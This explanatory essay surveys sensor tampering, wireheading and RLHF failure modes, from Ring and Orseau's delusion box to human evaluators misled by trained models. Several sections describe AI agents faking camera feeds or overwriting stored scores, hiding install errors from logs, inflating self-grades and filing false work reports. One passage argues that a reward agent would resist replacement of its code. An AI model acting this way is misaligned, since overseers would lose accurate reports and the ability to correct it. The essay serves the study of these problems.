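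*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses the same test to judge what an agent values, because behaviour alone rarely settles it. Its example is Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. Describing her as caring about the world is more natural than describing her as caring only about observations, because the second description has to add an intense dislike of the particular observation of entering the simulation. The post compares this to deterministic and non-deterministic finite automata, two kinds of abstract machine. A deterministic automaton can do whatever a non-deterministic one does, but may need exponentially more states, so it makes sense to call a machine non-deterministic if that description is simpler.

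The test doesn't work on an agent that doesn't know it can fool its sensors, because the agent will act the same way whether it wants clips or images of clips. Both descriptions fit its behaviour without special additions, so one would have to look inside the agent to find out which is right.

### When the designer wants the image itself

A perceptual objective can also be exactly right. If an advertising agency wants only a picture of ten thousand paperclips, an objective that scores the picture covers everything the agency cares about. A computer-generated picture will do, and nobody would call it a fake, because the agency never wanted the paperclips themselves.

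Even then, the agency wants the picture on its customers' screens, and an agent scored on the picture at its own input could produce one there and stop. The agency presumably also cares about its budget and its studio, which don't appear in the picture, so an objective that is right about the picture still leaves them out.

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* claims that an advanced agent can achieve almost no goal people have in mind solely by arranging to see certain pixels. In its example, a teacher shows an AI strawberries and other objects through a webcam to teach it what a strawberry is. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean the cause of the pixels, but the AI might learn that it means a certain arrangement of pixels. The AI might then try to carry out a task involving strawberries by putting a picture in front of its webcam.

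## Producing the observation without the thing observed, and when that pays

Putting a picture in front of the webcam is one of many ways to produce the right pixels without the right object. An agent with enough access could interfere at any stage from the workshop's tray to the stored score.

| Stage | One way to interfere |
|---|---|
| The scene before the lens | The arm lays cardboard cut-outs of paperclips on the tray |
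| The viewpoint | The arm turns the camera so that 31 clips in the heap are visible instead of 22 |
| The sensor | The arm scratches clip-shaped marks into the lens |
| The transmitted feed | The agent replaces the live feed with a recording of a fuller tray |
| The counting program | The agent edits the program to count every clip twice |
| The stored score | The agent overwrites the number in memory |

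The viewpoint is the hardest stage to judge, since an honest worker might also turn the camera to see the heap better. A robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues call such a change tampering only when it takes the relation between the image and the task outside the range the designers intended. They also give a clearer case, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving.

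Editing the counting program or the stored score doesn't change the image, so *V(s) = U(O(s))* doesn't change either, provided *U* still stands for the original count. An agent that rates possible futures with the original program therefore gains nothing by editing it, but an agent that maximises whatever number ends up in memory can gain by tampering at any stage. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online post, reserves "wireheading" for direct control of the reward signal and has separate names for tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. Many writers use the word for all three. It comes from experiments in which, as Hibbard (2011) recalls in *Model-based Utility Functions*, rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

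Interfering at a later stage usually takes less work per clip. The arm has to cut out and place each cardboard clip, whereas one edit to the feed can show any number of clips. But the arm can reach the tray from the start, while editing the feed requires access to the cable and some knowledge of how the camera encodes its images.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study agents that already have this access. They split everything outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which here means the workshop and its camera. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, like a device on the camera's cable. The inner environment sends out an observation, *oᵉ*, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives the result:

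*o = d(oᵉ)*

Each of the agent's actions has two parts, *a = (d, aᵉ)*, where *d* is a program for the box and *aᵉ* is an ordinary action in the inner environment. In a single step, the agent might close the gripper and have the box add a thousand clips to the image. At the start, the box passes on every observation unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nobody in the workshop could discover the deception by inspecting the box.

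*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a simple version of this set-up. One tile of a small grid lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once it does, every percept carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could earn elsewhere on the grid.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents. All of them are built like AIXI, but they differ in what they score and in how they weight the future:

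- The reward agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps ahead.
- The goal agent scores 1 when its observations meet a certain condition, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some later time.

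### When the reward agent uses the box

The reward agent can have the box replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether this is its best plan depends on *p* = *P(box)*, the probability it assigns to the box existing. Let *r* be the average reward per step that the agent expects from ordinary work in a world with a box.

If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 per step. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. Trying is therefore worth at least *p* per step. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets *r* per step in a world with a box. For a world without one, Ring and Orseau make the assumption most favourable to honest work, a reward of 1 per step. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most *pr + (1 − p)*. The agent is certain to use the box once

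*p > pr + 1 − p*, which is the same as *p > 1/(2 − r)*

| Honest reward per step, *r* | Agent certain to use the box once *P(box)* exceeds | Gain per step if the box exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

The threshold rises with *r* because an agent that already receives 0.9 per step can gain only 0.1 more, while on the assumption above it could lose as much as 1 per step if there is no box. But the threshold stays below 1 for any *r* below 1, and Hibbard notes that the agent can bring its estimate of *P(box)* as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, so a high reward for honest work can delay the use of the box but not prevent it.

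The agent switches no later than the point the formula gives, and it may switch much earlier. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 whether or not there is a box, and the arm can keep working while the agent tries the box. Trying the box is then worth *p + 0.9(1 − p)*, which is more than 0.9 for any *p* above zero, so the agent would try it as soon as it suspected that a box existed.

If honest work earns the full reward, as a full tray does under the capped count, *r* is 1 and the agent gains nothing by using the box. An agent with a half-empty tray still has a reason to use it.

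### The goal, prediction and knowledge agents

For the goal agent, let *n* be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal, and let *l* be the number of steps that real work would take. Reaching the goal after *k* steps is worth 2⁻ᵏ. Using the box is worth at least *p* × 2⁻ⁿ and real work is worth at most 2⁻ˡ, so the agent is certain to use the box once

*p > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ*

If the goal is an image of a thousand clips, the box can deliver it in one step (*n* = 1). If bending and stacking the wire would take eleven steps, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent would give up certain success in eleven steps for anything above about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success in one. The threshold is this low because the value halves with each step of delay. If each step reduced the value by only 1%, the threshold would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

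The prediction agent uses the box because observations it chooses itself are easier to predict than the workshop. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half the total weight of the environments that the agent still considers possible. It therefore makes roughly −log₂ *w* errors before it can predict an environment that it initially gave weight *w*. Suppose it gave a weight of one in eight to all environments with a delusion box together, and one in a million to the actual workshop with its box. It would need about 3 errors to conclude that a box exists, but about 20 to learn how the workshop behaves. Once it believes in the box, it can have the box show a black image forever and never make another error.

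Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge agent will not consistently use the box, though their argument allows occasional use, for example to see how it works. When the box shows images from a program the agent wrote, the agent may confirm that the box exists, but it learns nothing about which of the many possible workshops lies behind it. It has to look at the workshop to rule out more possibilities. The argument applies to an agent that, when planning, already knows how the true environment will respond, and Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

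*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions under which a knowledge agent may prefer real observations: the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent cannot predict the environment. A box with a source of true randomness could keep surprising the agent with noise. Something similar happened in an experiment by Burda and colleagues that Metoyer (2026) describes in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Agents trained to seek surprises had a "noisy TV" and an action for changing its channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still mastered their task.

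The knowledge agent is also of limited use to someone who needs paperclips, because it would try to learn what happens to a clip in a furnace as much as how to make one. Hibbard calls the agent's way of scoring histories very specialised, and looks for a way to avoid delusion that would also work for agents with other purposes.

### What the arguments take for granted

Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Hibbard confirms that the arguments for the reward, goal and prediction agents are mathematical in form but not complete proofs. He adds that they do not depend on how AIXI assigns initial probabilities.

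The arguments assume an agent that plans optimally and has explored enough to become confident that a box exists. An agent that stops exploring early, as AIXI may, could underestimate *P(box)* forever. An agent might also become confident that a box exists from its rewards alone because, as *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues, no observation can refute the idea that the reward itself was what pleased people. The box in these arguments also takes no effort or resources to use, works at once and never attracts attention.

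Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result under stronger assumptions. Their agent can tamper in every state, and tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1. Actions that work on the task earn at most *r* < 1 on average. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Working for one step and then acting optimally is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, so tampering is better in every state.

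The result holds for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward would tamper. Turner's blue-pixel agent needed foresight because it had to fetch the paint first. Here the tampering action is available at every step and earns more reward than working on the task.

Africa and Ting tested two small language models in a case close to these assumptions. Each model answered a question or summarised a news article, then graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. On the summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95, while its score on an automatic measure of quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, the reward and the quality score were both about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. This is possible because the grade and the answer are separate parts of the model's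 action, as *d* and *aᵉ* are.

Part of the inflation did not come from the incentive. When an outside measure determined the reward, the models' grades for their own summaries still exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

### Is a deluded agent harmless?

An agent that has set its feed to show ten thousand clips may still have reason to act. It can't raise its score any further, but events in the workshop could lower it. Someone might unplug the device on the cable, replace the agent's program or switch off the computer.

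Nothing in the environment can alter the agents described so far. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. (An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code.) Each action now has a third part, the agent's proposal for its own next version. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

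They argue that the optimal reward agent then behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent, under two special conditions:

- The code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action at every step and makes the box deliver a reward of 0.
- The agent can falsify its reward and still receive everything that the inner environment sends, including the true reward, in the rest of its observation.

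The agent has the box deliver a reward of 1 while the original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent scores its situation. Since both agents look equally far ahead, the same policy is optimal for both.

In the workshop, such an agent would no longer need paperclips, but it would have a reason to stop anyone with a screwdriver from reaching the cable. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a related agent might secure the safe place it needs before using the box.

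The result depends on what happens to the reward after the takeover. If the simpleton left the box delivering a reward of 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced, so it would have no reason to resist. Ring and Orseau believe the special case has a more general meaning and find it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but their argument covers only the special case.

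A survival agent need not be very active either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action for good, even if the action later becomes safe.

The second condition matters because an agent that can't see its surroundings can't easily defend itself. The reward agent only has to overwrite one number, so it can still watch for threats. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a person, can still reason and receive information. The goal agent and the prediction agent have to replace the images they receive. The goal agent might look for a safe place before using the box, or use it at once if it decides that pursuing its goal in the real world is too dangerous. The prediction agent risks errors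 whenever it looks at the world, but it has to look to protect itself.

The knowledge agent also has to protect its code, because it can't learn much as a simpleton. But it gains nothing from staying intact unless it also learns something new, so it doesn't turn into a survival agent.

How far an agent would go to protect a false feed also depends on how far ahead it looks. An agent that adds up rewards over only the next ten steps has little reason to prepare for an inspection next week. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that a long-running agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. This would be true of an agent that cares about the very distant future and considers every remaining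 threat worth removing. The claim doesn't follow from the survival result, which shows only that the agent's best policy is the one that best preserves its code.

### Cost, detection and available actions

Real tampering takes time and may fail. Suppose the arm needs *n* steps to install a false feed and earns nothing during that time, but afterwards earns 1 per step forever. Tampering is then worth γⁿ/(1 − γ), and honest work at *r* per step is worth *r*/(1 − γ), so tampering pays if

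*γⁿ > r*

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 will accept up to 6 steps of preparation to tamper with the camera, and one with γ = 0.99 will accept up to 68. A preparation time long enough to deter the first agent may therefore not deter the second.

The chance of being caught has a similar effect. Suppose preparation takes no time, but at each step there is a 1% chance that someone discovers the false feed, after which the agent earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, tampering is worth about 50, while honest work at 0.6 per step is worth 60. If the chance of discovery is only 0.1% per step, tampering is worth about 91 and becomes the better plan.

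The consequences of being caught matter as much as the chance of it. If a person who finds a photograph over the lens merely removes it and lets the arm go back to work, an agent that needed no time to put it there has lost nothing, even if discovery was certain. If the arm uses the same camera to see its work, a false image also hides the wire from it, a drawback the designer doesn't have to impose. Everitt and colleagues note that this reduces the incentive to tamper, and that the incentive returns if the agent and the reward function use separate observations. A second camera that only the arm uses would therefore make false images on the scoring camera more attractive.

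Metoyer measured how a penalty affects tampering in a small simulated world where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received rewards for reaching the goal and for relieving three internal needs, and one of its actions reset all three needs at once. When this action carried no penalty, 1 of 20 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 runs did, and with a penalty of 0.1, 20 did, the same as when the reset action had no effect.

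However, the agents that could reset their needs without penalty did not follow the policy that maximized their reward. Metoyer shows that an agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75 in total, with or without the reset. On each of 200 sample layouts, some route that reset the needs once or twice and then reached the goal earned at least 1.46. The trained agents kept resetting their needs, otherwise acted almost at random, and earned about 0.7. An easy source of reward can therefore keep a system from learning its task even when a better planner would collect that reward and also do the task. A penalty for resetting is useful for this reason as well as for its effect on which policy is optimal.

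The balance also depends on how hard the honest work is. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that left room for shortcuts. For example, one model had to search a large log for certain entries, but found a file with the answers and copied them. Thaman then made the honest solutions harder, with larger files and tighter limits, and left the shortcuts as they were. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23. The share of attempts with an exploit rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, and from 0% to 1.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the latter increase is too small to be reliable on its own.

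Thaman restricted shortcuts by limiting access to files, protecting the evaluation and adding checks on intermediate steps. The average share of attempts with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success at the tasks hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The most common exploits were skipping or faking required steps and using leaked information. Although most of the exploits were not sensor tampering, they involve the same choice between an honest route and an easier one, and that choice depended on how hard each route was.

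Whether the agent has an easier route to the observation depends on the actions available to it. New tools add actions both individually and in combination. For example, a printer and an arm together can put a photograph over the lens of the workshop's camera, which the printer couldn't do alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a designer who checks each tool separately will miss most of what the agent can do.

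Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that if evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. The proof assumes that a fixed share of tool pairs interact in a way that affects the quality of the result, so the number of these interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

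### Why greater capability tends to shift the balance

A more capable agent can find the cable sooner, install a false feed in fewer steps and hide it better. It can also look further ahead, which makes long preparation worthwhile. But it is also better at the real task, which reduces its incentive to tamper, as the threshold for the reward agent shows. An arm that fills the tray in a minute gains less from a photograph of a full tray than one that keeps dropping its clips.

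Tampering usually becomes the better option because honest work can only score so high. However skilled the arm becomes, a real tray can never score as high as the synthetic feed in state F. As skill grows, the gain from tampering shrinks towards a minimum above zero, while tampering may keep getting easier. If an ordinary scene can earn the full score, as under the capped count, the gain falls to zero and greater skill may make the agent more honest.

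Wang and Huang conjecture a threshold below which an agent puts all its resources into production. Above it, further production brings so little that the agent puts some of its resources into making its work harder to evaluate. By this they mean producing outputs too complex for the evaluator to assess accurately, not changing the evaluator's code. Their partial analysis relies on diminishing returns, and they say a complete proof would need a condition they have not verified in general.

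The experimental evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns shortcuts other than sensor tampering. Metoyer cites work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with sharp transitions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports a scale threshold in its coding environment, where visible exploits appeared only in models that could reason about the evaluator when asked.

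*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared. On these tasks a strong model could write a working program, which would pass both sets of tests, while a weak model may be able to pass only the visible ones.

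The two trends are compatible if an agent's choice depends on how much easier the shortcut is than the honest work. Capability makes both easier, so whether it favours tampering depends on the task and on how well the designer has protected the chain from the tray to the score. Everitt and colleagues doubt that protection alone is enough, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They use causal diagrams to look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

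## When the observer is a person who sees only part of the world

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person watches pairs of short videos of a system's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick. Further training then makes the system more likely to behave in ways that score well.

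The person may care only about what happens in the world, but can judge only what the videos show. If two runs in the workshop look the same on video, the person has no reason to prefer either, even if in one of them the arm emptied the drawer into a furnace. RLHF therefore trains the system on a perceptual objective, with the person's view as the sensor.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, but the same method failed with a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It held its hand between the camera and the object, so it looked as if it had taken hold. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, but this kind of fix is possible only after someone has noticed the problem.

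### Believed return and actual return

Lang and colleagues turn the problem into a general model, in which the agent sees the full state of the world and the person sees only observations. Let *h* be a run, meaning a whole sequence of states, and let *O(h)* be what the person sees of it. The model has five steps:

1. The agent produces a run *h*. Its true value to the person is the return *G(h)*, the total of the rewards for its states.
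2. The person sees only *O(h)*, such as a video or a log file.
3. The person forms a belief about what happened. *B(h′|o)* is the probability that the person gives to the run *h′* after observing *o*.
4. The person values the observation at the average return under this belief, *U(o) = Σ B(h′|o) G(h′)*.
5. Of two observations, the person usually picks the one with the higher value. The probability of picking *o* over *o′* is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where *d* = *U(o)* − *U(o′)* and β measures how reliable the choices are. With β = 1, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

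Ordinary RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so the reward model treats *U(O(h))* as the value of the run. If the observations contain no noise, the reward model will learn *U(O(h))* exactly, up to a constant, given enough comparisons. Training then maximises *J_obs*, the average believed return of a policy's runs, instead of *J*, their average true return.

The score still has the form *V(s) = U(O(s))*, except that *U* now comes from the person's environmental objective. Runs that look the same to the person therefore still get the same score.

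If the person saw everything, the choices would determine *G* up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is optimal. *J_obs* also equals *J* if the person reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. Such a person would know how often the arm uses photographs and would discount every image of a full tray accordingly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

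A person with a partial view can overrate a run or underrate it. The overestimation error of a run, *E⁺*, is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, *E⁻*, is the amount by which the true return exceeds the believed return, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

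- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher believed return.
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true return.

An arm that lays a photograph of paperclips on the tray inflates its results. An arm that stops after every clip to hold it up to the camera may be overjustifying, because the person sees the work more accurately but gets fewer clips. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it explaining last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

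Neither definition mentions intentions. "Deceptive" here means only that the policy systematically causes false beliefs and gets a better score as a result.

The theorem that links the two failures assumes observations without noise. Suppose one policy maximizes the true return but not the believed return, and another does the reverse. The second policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

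The reason takes only a few lines. For any policy, the believed return minus the true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error:

*J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻*

The second policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the first, so the left side is larger for the second. The right side must be larger too, which requires a higher *E⁺* or a lower *E⁻*. The policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation if *E⁺* is higher, and of overjustification if *E⁻* is lower.

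The theorem doesn't show how often RLHF leads to a bad policy. In some settings the same policy is optimal for both returns, and the theorem then rules nothing out.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Lang and colleagues work through a case in which an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The user sees only the log, and the agent can add an instruction that discards any error messages.

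| What happens after the drivers are installed | True return | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | Drivers installed |
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error |
| CUDA fails and the agent has hidden the error | −5 | Drivers installed |

The extra point lost in the last row is a penalty, *r*, for hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues let *r* vary. The first and last rows produce the same log. Let *p_H* be the probability that a person who sees this log assigns to a hidden failure. If *p_H* is 0.5, the person values the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure the person can see.

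If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three options compare as follows:

| Policy | Average true return | Average believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The user overrates that policy by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation.

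The agent scores better by hiding errors than by logging normally as long as *p_H*, the probability the person assigns to a log without a CUDA message concealing a failure, is below 5/(5 + *r*). This threshold is about 0.83 with the penalty *r* = 1 used here, and would fall to 0.5 with a penalty of 5.

More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and *p_H* is 0.9. Stopping after the drivers is now the best policy, with a true return of 1, but the person sees the same log as after a hidden failure and so values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging has a true and believed return of −2.5, and hiding errors has a believed return of −2.86. RLHF therefore selects trying CUDA with normal logging, even though the installation will probably fail, because a visible error shows that the agent isn't hiding one. This is overjustification, and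 it lowers the user's true return by 3.5.

When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best policy, but RLHF will not select it, however suspicious the person is. An agent that tries to install CUDA and hides errors produces either the same log as an agent that stops or a log of a successful installation, which the person likes much better.

In a companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for it. NumPy installs silently unless the agent asks for a long log, which the person dislikes. Suppose the installation has an even chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1. If a person who sees no message about NumPy thinks the probability of a silent success is above 30%, the agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for it. Otherwise, it tries to install NumPy and shows the long log. Lang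 and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples, with a program in place of the person. The agents switched policies where the formulas predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example.

### When feedback leaves the objective open

Part of the trouble is the reward model's false assumption that the person saw everything. A designer who knew the person's beliefs could correct this by looking for a return function that explains the choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the search may still not have a single answer. The choices determine *G* only up to a constant and any function *G′* that meets two conditions:

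- *G′* averages to zero under the person's belief, whatever the person observes.
- *G′* is a possible return function, which means that it comes from adding up rewards for individual states.

They call the set of such functions the ambiguity, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns returns into believed returns and **Γ** turns rewards for states into returns.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. When the installation succeeds, there are no errors, so the log is the same whether or not the agent gave the instruction to discard them. Suppose the person seeing this log considers the two cases equally likely. The person's choices then depend only on the average value of the two successes, which is 11. Both successes are in fact worth 11, but values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with hidden errors would explain the choices equally well. If the reward model learned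 those values, hiding errors would be worth 8 on average and normal logging −1.5. The agent would then hide errors even though the designer had described the person's beliefs perfectly.

In the NumPy example, the designer can resolve the ambiguity. Only one log is unclear, since it may follow a silent success or a decision to skip NumPy. The designer can work out the value of skipping NumPy from other logs. Comparing a run that fails at once with a run that does nothing gives the penalty for a failure. Removing that penalty from the value of a run that installs Python and then fails gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The person's rating of the unclear log is an average of this value and the value of a silent success, so the designer can calculate the value of a silent success, provided the person gives some probability to both explanations.

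Two runs that look the same to the person can therefore get different scores. A perceptual objective would have to give them the same score, but the corrected reward model scores the states themselves and uses the person's feedback about observations only to learn the states' values. This requires the training process to have access to the states, as it does in this model.

Lang and colleagues compared the two methods on their examples in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three settings. In the fourth, the agent continued to hide errors because of the remaining ambiguity. One of the three successful settings was also ambiguous in theory, and they attribute that success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned returns.

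The person's beliefs are hard to describe, because nobody who looks at a log assigns a probability to every sequence of states the computer might have gone through. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. The person gives each feature a weight and rates what they see by adding up the weights of the features they believe are present. If the designer knows that a person who praised the robot hand believed it was grasping the ball, the designer can credit the praise to grasping rather than hovering.

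One of their examples shows that a single extra rating may be enough to remove an ambiguity. A person rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The person believes none of the four has a flaw, so the ratings give no information about how much flaws matter. Even a return function that rewards security flaws would fit them perfectly. Suppose the person also rates a fifth piece, which has a flaw they notice but otherwise looks the same as the piece with the missed flaw. If they rate the fifth piece at 1 and the other at 5, the weight of a security flaw must be −4. The training process can then penalise the missed flaw too, as long as it can detect that flaw.

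More generally, the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the feature beliefs the person forms about the observations. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate the features and the beliefs, but they report no experiments.

People's choices also depend on beliefs about things that a video of the run could not show. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirms in a human study that preferences depend on how capable people believe the agent is. *RLHS* (2025) deals with people who wrongly predict the later consequences of an interaction.

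### When a helpful assistant has reason to hide something

An assistant may limit what a person sees even if the two have the same goals. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistant that wants whatever the person wants, but has to learn what that is. Both see only part of the world. An action interferes with observations if it gives the person less information than another action that would have the same effect on everything else. They find three reasons for an assistant to choose such actions:

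- The assistant knows something the person doesn't, and can pass it on only through what it lets the person see.
- The person chooses whatever brings the best immediate result, and the assistant can learn more about their preferences by withholding some information. For example, a shopper who doesn't know the prices may reveal which colour they prefer.
- The person makes more mistakes when given complete information, so the assistant makes the choice easier by leaving some of it out.

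The second reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer, or plays optimally. In the first case, an equally good solution always exists in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, though it may require a code that people would find unnatural.

So an assistant that has hidden something may still have the right objective. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But in the installation example, the person doesn't know the policy, and the agent gains from the resulting mistake.

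### Evaluators who run out of time

People may also miss things that are in plain view. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer, and the evaluator had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and the evaluator had ten minutes to check it. The evaluators could read the passage and run the program, so their limits were time and skill.

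RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate for answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and for programs by 14.3 points. The share that was correct hardly changed. On questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training, evaluators' approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models. For programs that were wrong both times, approval rose by 18.3 points.

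The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong. The training reward helps explain these programs. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. No person supplied rewards during training, and both models had only about 7 billion parameters. But the evaluators who later approved the wrong outputs were people, and their overestimation error, as Lang and colleagues define it, rose.

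People may judge more accurately when they have more time. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) regards users as the most faithful judges of coding agents and as relatively hard to fool, because they judge whether the work is useful to them. Training on user feedback raised scores on one of the team's private benchmarks by 13.3 points. The team also holds that every method of checking is only a proxy for what people intend, and that training widens the gap between the proxy and the intent.

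A user can find out whether an agent's work is useful only by using it, and may have to rely on the agent's report until then. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to repair a database with missing tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user challenged its report.

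Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports sampled from real programming sessions. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which users had challenged and the agents had then admitted, 69% overstated the success of the work. The study measures how common these claims are and doesn't show that training caused them. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who gives credit for reported success may reward the report rather than the work.

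### A monitor that reads the whole record

An agent's actions usually leave a record even if its evaluator never reads it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use this record to make deception unprofitable. Their method has three participants, all of them language models:

- The agent does the task and receives a reward, *R_obs*, based on a partial view of its work.
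- The monitor reads the full record and either points out a deception or reports that there is none.
- The verifier, which doesn't change during training, checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score, *V*. The score is positive for a correct accusation, zero for a correct report of no deception, and negative for a false accusation or a missed deception.

The monitor learns to maximise *V*, and the agent learns to maximise *R_obs* − λ*V*, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the agent gets no bonus when *V* is negative. The monitor trains faster than the agent so that it can keep up with new forms of deception. Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest in every equilibrium if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty for deception exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's mistakes. An imperfect verifier is good enough if its average score is never off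 by more than half the reward for a correct accusation and the penalty is large enough to allow for these errors.

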